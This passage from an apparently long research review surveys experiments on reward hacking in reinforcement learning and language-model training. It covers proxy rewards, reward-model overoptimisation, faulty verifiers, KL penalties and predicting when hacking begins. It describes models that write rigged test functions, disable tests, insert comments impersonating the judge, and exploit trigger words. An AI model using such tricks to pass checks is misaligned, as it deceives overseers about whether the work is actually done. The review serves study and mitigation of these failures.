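| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Wrong scope | Sudden |
| COVID | Health cost too small | Wrong weights | None |
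| COVID | Political cost left out | Wrong concept | Sudden |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Wrong weights | None |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | Wrong concept | None |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost of treatment | Wrong concept | Gradual |

True reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly. It fell for only one of the four proxies with wrong weights, compared with four of the other five, but nine hand-made cases are too few to establish that wrong weights are safer.

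The clearest case is a highway merge. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks learn to merge the self-driving car onto the highway, which slows traffic a little, while larger networks park it on the ramp. For example, nine cars might drive along a 3-kilometre road at 30 metres per second if nobody merges, and at 25 if a tenth car joins them. With the merge, the average speed is 25 metres per second and every trip takes 120 seconds. With the tenth car parked, the average speed rises to 27 and nine trips take 100 seconds, but the tenth car is still on the ramp when the simulation ends. If the simulation ends after 1,000 seconds, the average commute is at least 190 seconds.

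"Sudden" here refers to a difference between separately trained networks of neighbouring sizes, not a collapse during a single training run. A designer who tested small networks and extended the trend would have expected the larger ones to merge too.

Pan and colleagues varied the agent in three other ways. In the traffic task, they rounded the agent's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer control left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. In the COVID task, more testing gave the agent better information about infections, and the true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, they trained an agent for longer on a reward with too small a penalty for jerky movement. Proxy and true reward both rose at first, and then the true reward fell. Larger networks had done no harm with a proxy of this kind, so one kind of extra optimisation may lower the true reward even when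 another does not.

More capable agents sometimes did better on the true reward. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks shot less but flew better, so they survived longer and scored points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game keeps running, which earns a high proxy reward.

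Whether the insulin result is a failure depends on whose intent counts. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues assumed prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, and at those prices the extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved. A patient who cannot afford the insulin may see this as a failure, but a patient with good insurance would probably prefer the larger network.

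A proxy reward can fail under stronger optimisation even if it looks sound on the episodes a designer has seen. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 episodes, once for a barely trained policy and once for the policy with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was positive in most cases, including some where the true reward fell. It was negative when the proxy was average speed in the traffic-merging task. Each correlation was measured on episodes from a single policy, so it gives little information about a policy that behaves quite differently.

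Pan and colleagues tried to detect such policies without access to the true reward by comparing an agent's choices with those of a smaller, trusted agent in the same situations. Each of their detectors worked on some tasks but performed close to chance on at least one other.

### Learned reward models

When developers train a language model on human preferences, the proxy is usually a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before its answers get worse. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the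 labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

They optimised either with PPO or with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The gold score rose and then fell under both. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score was close to

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

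PPO: d(α − β log d)

α sets how steeply the score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors offset that rise. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. For PPO, the same α fitted proxies of every size, and only β varied.

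The fall in gold score must come from something other than random noise in the proxy, such as types of answer that the proxy consistently overrates. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. As the proxy score rises, the gold score would then keep rising, on average, at half the rate.

More preference data raised the gold score, although proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one. In these runs, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. The experiments used models from the GPT-3 series and mostly default PPO settings, and Gao and colleagues warn that other settings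 may give different trends.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits results from methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Here, the score was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They treat the true values of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about the rest, so the best that any method can do is to pick the best of those answers that suit the prompt. If p is the share that suits it and K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy, the average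 gain is at most

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Gains therefore grow very slowly with data. If they were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise gains by only 40 per cent. The formula also suggests that the amount of optimisation, K, should grow roughly as log(pM), so doubling the data justifies raising K by about 0.69. Raising K further risks optimising the proxy's errors.

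Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gain depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The gain followed √log M closely, with an R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.947 and 0.992. But log M without the square root fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy, so the experiments are stronger evidence of slow growth than of this exact formula. They also added comparisons by adding new prompts, so some of the gain may come from the greater variety of prompts. They used best-of-n and a method that reweights sampled answers, and left tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

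### Collapses during a run

The gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments declined smoothly, but some language-model runs collapse abruptly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward comes from an evaluator, a language model that is asked questions about each solution, such as whether it is correct. When the researchers continued training far beyond the point where accuracy had stopped improving, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1 per cent of the prompts prevented the collapse. Stopping early also avoids it, but leaves the evaluator as easy to fool.

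*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from such training, describes a run that collapsed at step 1,302. The researchers suspected that the length limit was cutting answers off, and doubled it. The run collapsed again at step 1,416, so they blamed the reward instead. By step 1,000, exact match on held-out questions (the share of answers identical to the reference) had already fallen from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent, a warning sign that was not visible in the reward, which stood at about 0.50.

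Hacking can also stop early in training and then return. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that models trained on coding tasks first tried hacks that failed, then went back to solving the problems honestly, and began to hack successfully from about step 25. The pattern was the same in two models and across five seeds. A designer who checked the run during the honest phase could wrongly conclude that the hacking had stopped for good.

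### Predicting when hacking takes over

Developers would like to know before training how long a run can last before the model starts hacking. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, define hacking onset as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks, or the last step if a run never reaches that level. They ran GRPO 325 times on LeetCode programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The runs covered 33 recipes, which are combinations of model, problem order and settings such as the learning rate.

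Every run had a planted loophole. In 305 of them, the prompt mentioned that run_tests() would evaluate the solution but did not include the function's code. If the model wrote its own run_tests(), the training program ran that version, so a function that accepts anything earned full reward. In the other 20 runs, the program tested only the examples printed in the problem, so a model could memorise their answers. A solution earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing either the real tests or the loophole's weaker check, so a successful hack earned the same reward as a correct answer.

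Deng and colleagues classified every rollout as correct, hacking or other. For the run_tests() loophole, they counted a correct solution as hacking if it came with a rigged test function. Their hacking rate therefore includes attempts to cheat as well as wrong answers that earned reward.

The SimHack simulator represents the model by the probabilities that its rollout on each problem will be correct, a hack or something else, rather than by its billions of parameters. At each simulated step, it randomly draws a group of rollouts from the current probabilities for each problem scheduled by the recipe. It scores each rollout relative to its group, as GRPO does, and uses the scores to update the probabilities for all problems. SimHack estimates from real runs how strongly a hack on one problem raises the tendency to hack on every other, and scales the updates with the learning rate.

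The updates change the log-odds relative to "other", which keeps the three probabilities adding up to one. Suppose a problem starts with 30 per cent correct, 10 per cent hacking and 60 per cent other rollouts. If an update adds 1 to the log-odds of hacking, its share rises to 23 per cent, while correct falls to 26 and other to 51. The simulator repeats the run 100 times with fresh random draws to give a range of predicted onsets.

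Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model with one recipe, then used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes on the larger model. They had ten real runs of each of the eight. As a comparison, they used five of a recipe's ten runs to predict the median onset of the other five, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The table shows how far each prediction was from the real median.

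| Recipe for the 4B model | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Hack-prone problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Hack-prone problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
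| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The rank correlation between predicted and real onsets was 0.85 for SimHack and 0.67 for the five real runs, where 1 would mean that the recipes were in the right order. SimHack did better even though it simulates the larger model based on the smaller one, while the five runs used the larger model itself. This is possible because onset varies so much between seeds that the median of five runs is a poor estimate, whereas SimHack's median comes from 100 simulated runs.

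The zeros for the lower learning rate probably mean that hacking rarely took over within the run, so the median onset was the last step by definition and easy to predict. Excluding that setting, the average errors are 12.9 and 26.9 per cent. SimHack also had almost no advantage in predicting early onsets, which matter more than the median to a developer who wants a safe stopping point. On a penalty score (lower is better) for predicting the step by which a fifth of runs are past onset, SimHack got 0.079 and the five real runs got 0.083.

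Reusing the simulator takes little compute. The ten runs used to build it took about 133 GPU-hours, while a single run of the larger model took about 49. The simulator also needs many rollouts from the untrained target model to estimate the starting probabilities, and reference runs on the same problems with the same kind of loophole, so it cannot predict when a hack that nobody has yet detected will begin.

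### Rollouts, learning rate and the order of problems

Increasing the number of rollouts per problem can make reward hacking start earlier in training. If each rollout has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a hack, the chance of at least one hack among n rollouts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1.6 per cent for 16 rollouts and 6.2 per cent for 64. Deng and colleagues normally used 16 problems per step. If a hack were equally likely on each problem, the chance of at least one hack in a step would be 23 per cent with 16 rollouts per problem and 64 per cent with 64.

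GRPO also gives a rare success a very high score. If one rollout in 16 hacks the tests and the rest fail, the hack scores +3.9. In a group of 64, it scores +7.9 but is only one of the 64 rollouts averaged into the update. A larger group is also more likely to contain a hack, so the hack's expected push on the policy is about twice as large with 64 rollouts as with 16. But each step then uses four times as many rollouts, so hacking that starts at an earlier step may not start after fewer total rollouts, which is closer to what a developer pays for.

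A lower learning rate slows the spread of a hack, but it also slows learning of the intended task. Delaying the hack is useful only if the model has learned more of the task by the time hacking starts. When Deng and colleagues compared different orders of problems, they therefore also measured accuracy before hacking started, counting only correct solutions that didn't use the hack.

Many developers start with easy problems and move on to harder ones. In Deng and colleagues' runs, hacking began earlier with this order than with many others. They suggest that correct answers become rare once training reaches the hard problems, and so compete less with hacks. GRPO's scoring fits this explanation. On a hard problem, a hack may be the only success among 16 rollouts, in which case it scores +3.9. If seven other rollouts solve an easier problem honestly, the hack and the honest answers each score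 only +1.0, so most of the reward for passing goes to honest solutions.

Deng and colleagues used SimHack to screen other orders of the same problems and picked four hand-designed ones for real training. They compared these with a random order, an easy-first order and two orders based on how often the untrained model hacked each problem. On average, the four chosen orders delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6 per cent, which would move an onset at step 100 to about step 197. Accuracy before onset was 4.7 per cent higher in relative terms. These gains were measured in new training runs, so they are not just lucky simulated scores. But the loophole remained, and the new orders only gave the model more time to learn before hacking took over.

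The simulator also ranks problems by how strongly a hack on one spreads to the others. In the runs where a model could memorise the examples, the top-ranked problem was to count the ways to colour a grid. One rollout listed the answers for three grid sizes and returned zero for all others. Such obvious memorising was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong code that happened to pass the examples, but it came to dominate training. A developer who removed only the most frequent faults would have left it in place.

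### How common the hack is at the start

Deng and colleagues found that frequent hacking before training does not always lead quickly to hacking most of the time. One starting policy initially hacked more often than another but took substantially longer to reach onset. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report by Jessica Li, found that the starting rate is informative. In its experiments, Llama 3.2-1B had to write a story about an ancient forest, and part of the reward was secretly for using a particular word, which was different in each run.

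| Secretly rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Common words took over sooner, but even "Tuesday" had reached 47.7 per cent of stories by step 100. Li concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe if the model ever produces it. Above about 1 per cent, each doubling of the starting rate made a word take over three to five steps sooner. Below that, the relationship is less certain, because the three lowest rates correspond to one, two and three stories out of 640 and chance could easily have changed their order. The words also differed in how easily they fit the stories. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, while stories with "Tuesday" had to change in other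 ways, and "iron" became 20 percentage points more common in them.

The two results are compatible because the experiments held different things fixed. Li changed the word but kept the model and writing task the same, while Deng and colleagues compared starting policies that could differ in much more than their hacking rate. Li's other experiments show that the starting rate alone does not determine the result. In those experiments, Li secretly rewarded the word "silver" each time and changed only how the model earned the openly stated part of the reward, which depended on up to nine checks of the text.

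| How the model earned the open reward | Progress on the open task | Steps until half the texts had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | Almost none | 38 |
| Pass the easiest check | Perfect from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | Perfect from the start | 51 |
| Share of all nine checks passed | 0.67 rising to 0.95 | 58 |
| Share of seven checks passed | 0.72 rising to 0.90 | 77 |

The secret word, "silver", spread fastest when the open task was either too hard for the model or already solved. In both cases, all the texts in a group earn about the same open reward, so the secret word accounts for most of the difference in their total reward. If the model is still improving at the open task, the two rewards compete. Li also tried to block the word by adding a rule against the letter v, but this made hacking more likely because so many words contain a v that the open task became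 harder to improve on.

These runs are small and use little compute, and Li reports only one onset for each condition, so differences of a few steps may be noise. Secretly rewarding a word also differs from leaving a loophole in a test, because producing the word takes no skill, whereas a model must write a working rigged test function before it can get full reward from one.

### Fewer training problems

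Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues varied the data behind the reward model, but the policy's supply of training problems also matters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. The reward came from a weaker model, which judged each solution eight times without access to the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues could check the answers, so they could tell when the judge was wrong. They mainly studied a remedy in which a second player criticises each solution, but they also trained the model without this critic.

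In those runs, the judge's reward kept rising while accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. The model learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge. These comments appeared in about 90 per cent of its solutions when training was 30 per cent complete, and in nearly all of them when it was 60 per cent complete.

Kenton and colleagues then repeated the training on a random fifth of the problems, keeping all other settings the same. Reward on the training problems rose faster than with the full set, and accuracy on new problems was worse. They describe this as faster reward hacking, but some of it may be memorising, since the model saw each problem more often. After an initial period, the judge's reward on new problems rose more slowly than with the full set.

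Training on fewer problems widened the gap in reward between training problems and new ones a lot when the reward came from correct answers, but only a little when it came from the judge. Kenton and colleagues infer that tricks for persuading the judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. For example, a comment that impersonates the judge works on any problem, while a method for counting permutations helps with only some. If so, a model trained on a small number of exploitable problems could learn to hack many others.

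### Larger language models

Pan and colleagues' larger networks often did more harm, but the evidence on whether larger language models do the same is mixed. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold score was about the same. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, model size also made little difference to how fast hacking grew. Çağatan and Zhao found a gap between observed and hidden reward at every size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

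In one set of experiments, larger models hacked less. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusing. Another also compared the answer with keywords from a reference. A much larger model then judged whether each answer was a hack and whether it was worse than the trained model's answer from before reinforcement learning.

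| | 2B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks, form-only reward | 42.6% | 18.3% |
| Hacks, reward with keywords | 25.5% | 11.9% |
| Worse than before, form-only reward | not listed | 54.9% |
| Worse than before, reward with keywords | not listed | 26.4% |

With the form-only reward, the 32B model hacked less than half as often as the 2B model, but more than half of its answers were worse than before training. A low hacking rate therefore did not mean that training had helped. Improving the reward reduced hacking in both models.

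Model size also changed how the algorithms ranked in vulnerability to reward hacking. Yao and colleagues compared GRPO with two related algorithms, RLOO and DAPO, using an extreme reward that gave 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. RLOO compares each answer with the average of the others in its group, without dividing by the standard deviation. DAPO modifies GRPO's limits on how far an update can raise or lower probabilities. DAPO's hacking rate was 67.2 per cent in the 2B model, about the same as RLOO's, but 45.5 per cent in the 8B model, the lowest of the three. Across the sizes tested, RLOO stayed at 67 to 68 per cent and GRPO at 48 to 53 per cent.

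These results may differ from Pan and colleagues' because a larger language model has learned more before reinforcement learning begins, so it can earn more of the reward by doing the task as intended. Pan and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, so greater size mainly improved their ability to find a high-reward policy, whether or not it was the intended one. Li's results support this explanation only weakly. Without any special instruction in the prompt, "silver" took over at step 64 in the 1B model and step 66 in a 3B model. When the prompt told the models not to write about metals, it took over at steps 41 and 53, respectively. Greater skill at the task would not protect against an invalid reward.

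## Experiments with faulty verifiers and penalties in language-model training

When a language model trains on mathematics or code, its reward usually comes from a verifier, a program or second model that accepts or rejects each answer. Verifiers make mistakes, such as when a test suite accepts a program that fails on untested cases, and the program then receives the same reward as a correct one. Researchers disagree about how such mistakes affect training. In some experiments, the trained model produces only hacks that the starting model already produced, at about the same rate. In others, a hack that was rare at the start ends up in nearly every answer.

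### Random mistakes

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each and corrupted the test results. Each time a problem came up, the training program had a fixed chance of swapping pass and fail in all of that problem's results. The researchers then scored the model on 90 other problems using the correct results.

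Training without corruption raised the score from 0.487 to 0.890. Reversing up to 20 per cent of the groups lowered the final score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30 per cent lowered it by about two. At 40 per cent, the score dropped substantially. The 95 per cent interval at 20 per cent runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and Plesner and colleagues do not claim to have found a safe threshold.

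Reversing the results for a whole group changes only the sign of GRPO's scores, so a rollout that would have scored +1.7 scores −1.7. If this happens to a share p of the groups, the average push on the policy is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times its usual size. With p = 0.2, the push is 60 per cent as large and still in the right direction, so the model can still learn. Reversing results for individual rollouts at a rate of 10 per cent did more damage than reversing whole groups at the same rate. The best scores were 0.864 and 0.891 respectively, although the first figure comes from only two runs.

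*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general rule, based on the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. For a verifier that accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, the difference is 0.6. In the paper's analysis, wrong answers die out if the difference is positive, and the verifier's mistakes mainly affect how long this takes. If the difference is negative, wrong answers take over.

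Both results depend on the mistakes being random, which leaves the model no pattern to learn. Plesner and colleagues also tried replacing the tests with language-model judges, whose mistakes depend on the answer. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. They trained with each judge only once.

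Test suites also have systematic errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared training on leaky suites with training on repaired ones. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) cites the result as evidence of inheritance, meaning that the trained model's wrong programs seem to be ones the starting model already produced. These programs did not become more common on individual tasks.

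### Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added systematic errors to a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, which solved about 20 per cent of the sums before training and 90 per cent after training with a perfect verifier.

| Mistake | Result |
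|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the correct one | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapses to nearly zero |

The two trigger words had different effects because models learned a different habit along with each one. Models trained with "Certainly" put the word at the start and otherwise kept their mostly correct reasoning, while models trained with "python" wrote Python-like code and then made up its output. Once every rollout contains the trigger, the verifier accepts them all. GRPO learns from differences in reward between rollouts, so learning then stops and the model keeps whatever habits it has at that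 point.

Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with many short phrases, using one run per phrase. Accuracy tended to collapse if the phrase was common at the start and usually appeared in worse-than-average answers. If it usually appeared in better-than-average answers, accuracy levelled off. Rare phrases from bad answers died out, because learning to answer correctly made them rarer still. Even very rare words spread in Prime Intellect's experiments, but those words earned extra reward, whereas in Egashira and colleagues' experiments a correct answer without the phrase earned as much as a hack.

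The verifier's error rate before training was a poor predictor of the trained models' accuracy. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer mistakes than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate. A one-sided error probably teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate.

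### From 1 per cent of examples to 96 per cent of answers

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a hack that models pick up before reinforcement learning starts. The task is to combine numbers into a target, for example 3, 4 and 6 into 18 (3 × 4 + 6). The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. The model can edit both files, so it can change the target or make the test accept any answer. The reward depends on whether the test passes, while a hidden score records whether the answer solves the original problem.

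Of eight models trained directly on this reward, only two learned to hack. The researchers then trained the other models to imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and 1.2 per cent of these, fewer than 200, were hacks that o4-mini had produced without being told to. The models still hardly ever hacked after imitation, but reinforcement learning then raised Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate to 96.3 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B's rate stayed near zero after the same training, so including hacks in the examples does not always have this effect.

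The examples probably determined how Qwen2.5-7B hacked, although reinforcement learning greatly increased how often it did so. The model almost always disabled the test, which was one of the tricks in the examples. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack without any examples, always changed the problem instead, usually by moving the target to a number it could reach.

The behaviour also carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that hard-coded answers or used similar tricks rose from 3 per cent before any of this training to 38 per cent after it. A language model classified the solutions, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

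### The best policy under a KL penalty

Theory gives a reason to expect inheritance. If training maximises reward minus a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r/β)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, r is the reward for that answer, and ∝ means "proportional to". The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its reward and rescales the results so they add up to one.

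Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a prompt 30 per cent of the time and a particular wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. A faulty verifier gives both answers a reward of 1 and any other answer 0.

| | Correct answer | Accepted wrong answer | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 62% | 21% | 17% |
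| Best policy, β = 0.1 | 75% | 25% | 0% |

The correct answer stays three times as likely as the accepted wrong one at every strength, because training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Training therefore filters out rejected answers without changing the relative probabilities of the accepted ones.

Part of the disagreement could therefore come from how researchers count hacks. In the example, hacks rise from 10 to 25 per cent of all answers but remain 25 per cent of accepted ones. Pooling prompts can also make hacking appear to increase. Suppose the verifier accepts 90 per cent of answers to an easy prompt, and a tenth of those accepted are hacks. It accepts 10 per cent of answers to a hard prompt, and half of those accepted are hacks. With equal numbers of answers to each prompt, hacks make up 14 per cent of all accepted answers. If training raises acceptance to 100 per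 cent on both prompts without changing the share of hacks among accepted answers to either, the pooled share rises to 30 per cent.

However, counting cannot explain Khalifa and colleagues' result. A filter would have made honest solutions more common too, but several of their models lost the ability to solve the problems honestly as they learned to hack.

### How one prompt affects another

The formula describes the best policy, but actual training takes many small steps, often with no KL penalty, and training on one prompt changes the network used for all the others. Li and colleagues studied the effects of these differences in a toy model, a network with 101,706 parameters that multiplies two numbers from 2 to 9. There are only 64 prompts and 100 possible two-digit answers, so they could compute the probability of every answer exactly.

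Their verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each prompt. In one condition, every prompt had its own accepted wrong answer, and in another, all 64 prompts shared the same one. The verifier's error rate was the same in both, at one in 99 wrong answers. The researchers planted the accepted wrong answers during the network's initial training so that they made up about 12.8% of accepted answers, averaged over prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning with ten seeds per condition. If reinforcement learning only filtered out rejected answers, this percentage would not have changed.

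| | Different wrong answer for each prompt | Same wrong answer for all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hack share after training | 0.025 | 0.160 |
| Accuracy after training | 0.974 | 0.840 |
| Change in hack share | −0.104 | +0.028 |
| Change with the learning rate tripled | −0.098 | +0.600 |

The small increase at the normal learning rate is not reliable. The ten seeds ended with hack shares between 0.02 and 0.56, with a median of 0.11, below the starting value. At three times that learning rate, the hack share rose in all ten seeds when the prompts shared a wrong answer, but still fell when each prompt had its own. At ten times the normal rate, it also rose with separate wrong answers, and accuracy dropped to 0.275. In nearly every setting where training worked, hacking was more common with a shared wrong answer than with separate ones, but whether it rose or fell overall depended on the learning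 rate.

The explanation involves the baseline that training subtracts from each reward. An answer's push is roughly its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward for that prompt. Suppose the network answers "17", which is never correct, 2 per cent of the time on every prompt, and the verifier accepts half of all answers. A prompt that accepts "17" pushes it up by 0.02 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.01, and a prompt that rejects it pushes it down by 0.02 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.01. Because the prompts share parameters, these pushes partly add up:

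- If one prompt accepts "17", the total is 0.01 − 0.63 = −0.62.
- If 48 prompts accept it, the total is 0.48 − 0.16 = +0.32.
- If all 64 accept it, the total is +0.64.

In this simplified case, the wrong answer spreads if the share of prompts on which the verifier accepts it is larger than the verifier's average acceptance rate. That rate rises during training, so a wrong answer can spread early and become less common later. For example, once the verifier accepts 90 per cent of all answers, the total for a wrong answer accepted on 48 prompts is 0.10 − 0.29 = −0.19.

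A prompt on which the network never answers "17" has no effect, even if the verifier would accept that answer. The effect therefore depends on how much of the wrong answer's probability falls on prompts where the verifier accepts it. Li and colleagues checked this by using the same starting network and changing only the prompts on which the verifier accepted the answer. They also gave each prompt its own copy of the network, which removed the difference between shared and separate wrong answers. When the wrong answer was the same on every prompt, the copies' hack share fell by 0.090 and their accuracy reached 0.959.

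The mechanism is only a partial explanation, even in this tiny network. It correctly predicted the direction of the other prompts' combined effect for 70 per cent of the prompts tested, and the remaining effects were about as large.

Li and colleagues suggest that this could reconcile the earlier studies. The mistakes in Zhang's test suites are specific to individual tasks, while disabling the test in Countdown-Code and using Egashira and colleagues' trigger words both work on every problem. The random errors in Plesner and colleagues' main experiments never favour the same answer for long. But nobody has measured the relevant quantity in these larger models, and a hack that works on every problem does not always spread, as happened with Llama 3.1 8B.

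### Which mistakes to repair

Li and colleagues show that when a developer can fix only some of a verifier's mistakes, counting how many accepted wrong answers each repair removes can be misleading. Their verifier accepted two wrong answers for each of 64 prompts, one shared by all the prompts and one unique to that prompt. One repair removed the shared answer and the other removed the 64 unique ones, so each eliminated 64 mistakes.

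At the normal learning rate, accuracy after training was 98.7 per cent with the shared answer removed and 90.9 per cent with the separate ones removed. At three times the normal rate, the gap was 38 points. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so the reward did not reveal the errors. About 6 points of the gap also appeared in a control without shared parameters, because the starting network produced one kind of wrong answer more often than the other.

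### Reward up, correctness down

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, produced an extreme case in a real but small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The task was to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying it earned full reward. The researchers first trained the model to imitate a mixture of 30 per cent correct answers, 30 per cent hacks and 40 per cent rejected answers.

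GRPO then raised the verifier's acceptance rate from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while correctness fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. If training had only filtered out rejected answers, correctness would have risen to about 44 per cent. Copying the hint works on every prompt and is simpler than applying the rules, which may be why training favoured it. The setup made the hack unusually easy and common, so the run shows how far correctness can fall while reward rises, but not how often this happens.

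In a simpler simulation by Moya and colleagues, the result also depended on what share of accepted answers were hacks at the start. Correctness rose throughout when that share was 10 per cent, rose and then fell when it was 30 per cent, and fell from the start when it was 50 per cent. They attribute this partly to a feedback loop in which more frequent hacks contribute more to each update and so tend to become even more frequent.

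### Stronger KL penalties

A KL penalty strong enough to limit hacking can also limit what the policy learns. In the multiplication experiment, a penalty of β = 0.3 returned the mixture of accepted answers to its starting proportions, as the formula predicts. When each prompt had its own wrong answer, training without the penalty had been removing hacks, and the penalty reversed this. Accuracy was 82.1 per cent with the penalty and 97.8 per cent without it.

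Both the benefit and the drawback appear in larger models. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one setup, the models were rewarded for formatting and for final answers that a rule matched to the correct ones. In the other, the reward came from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

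| | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

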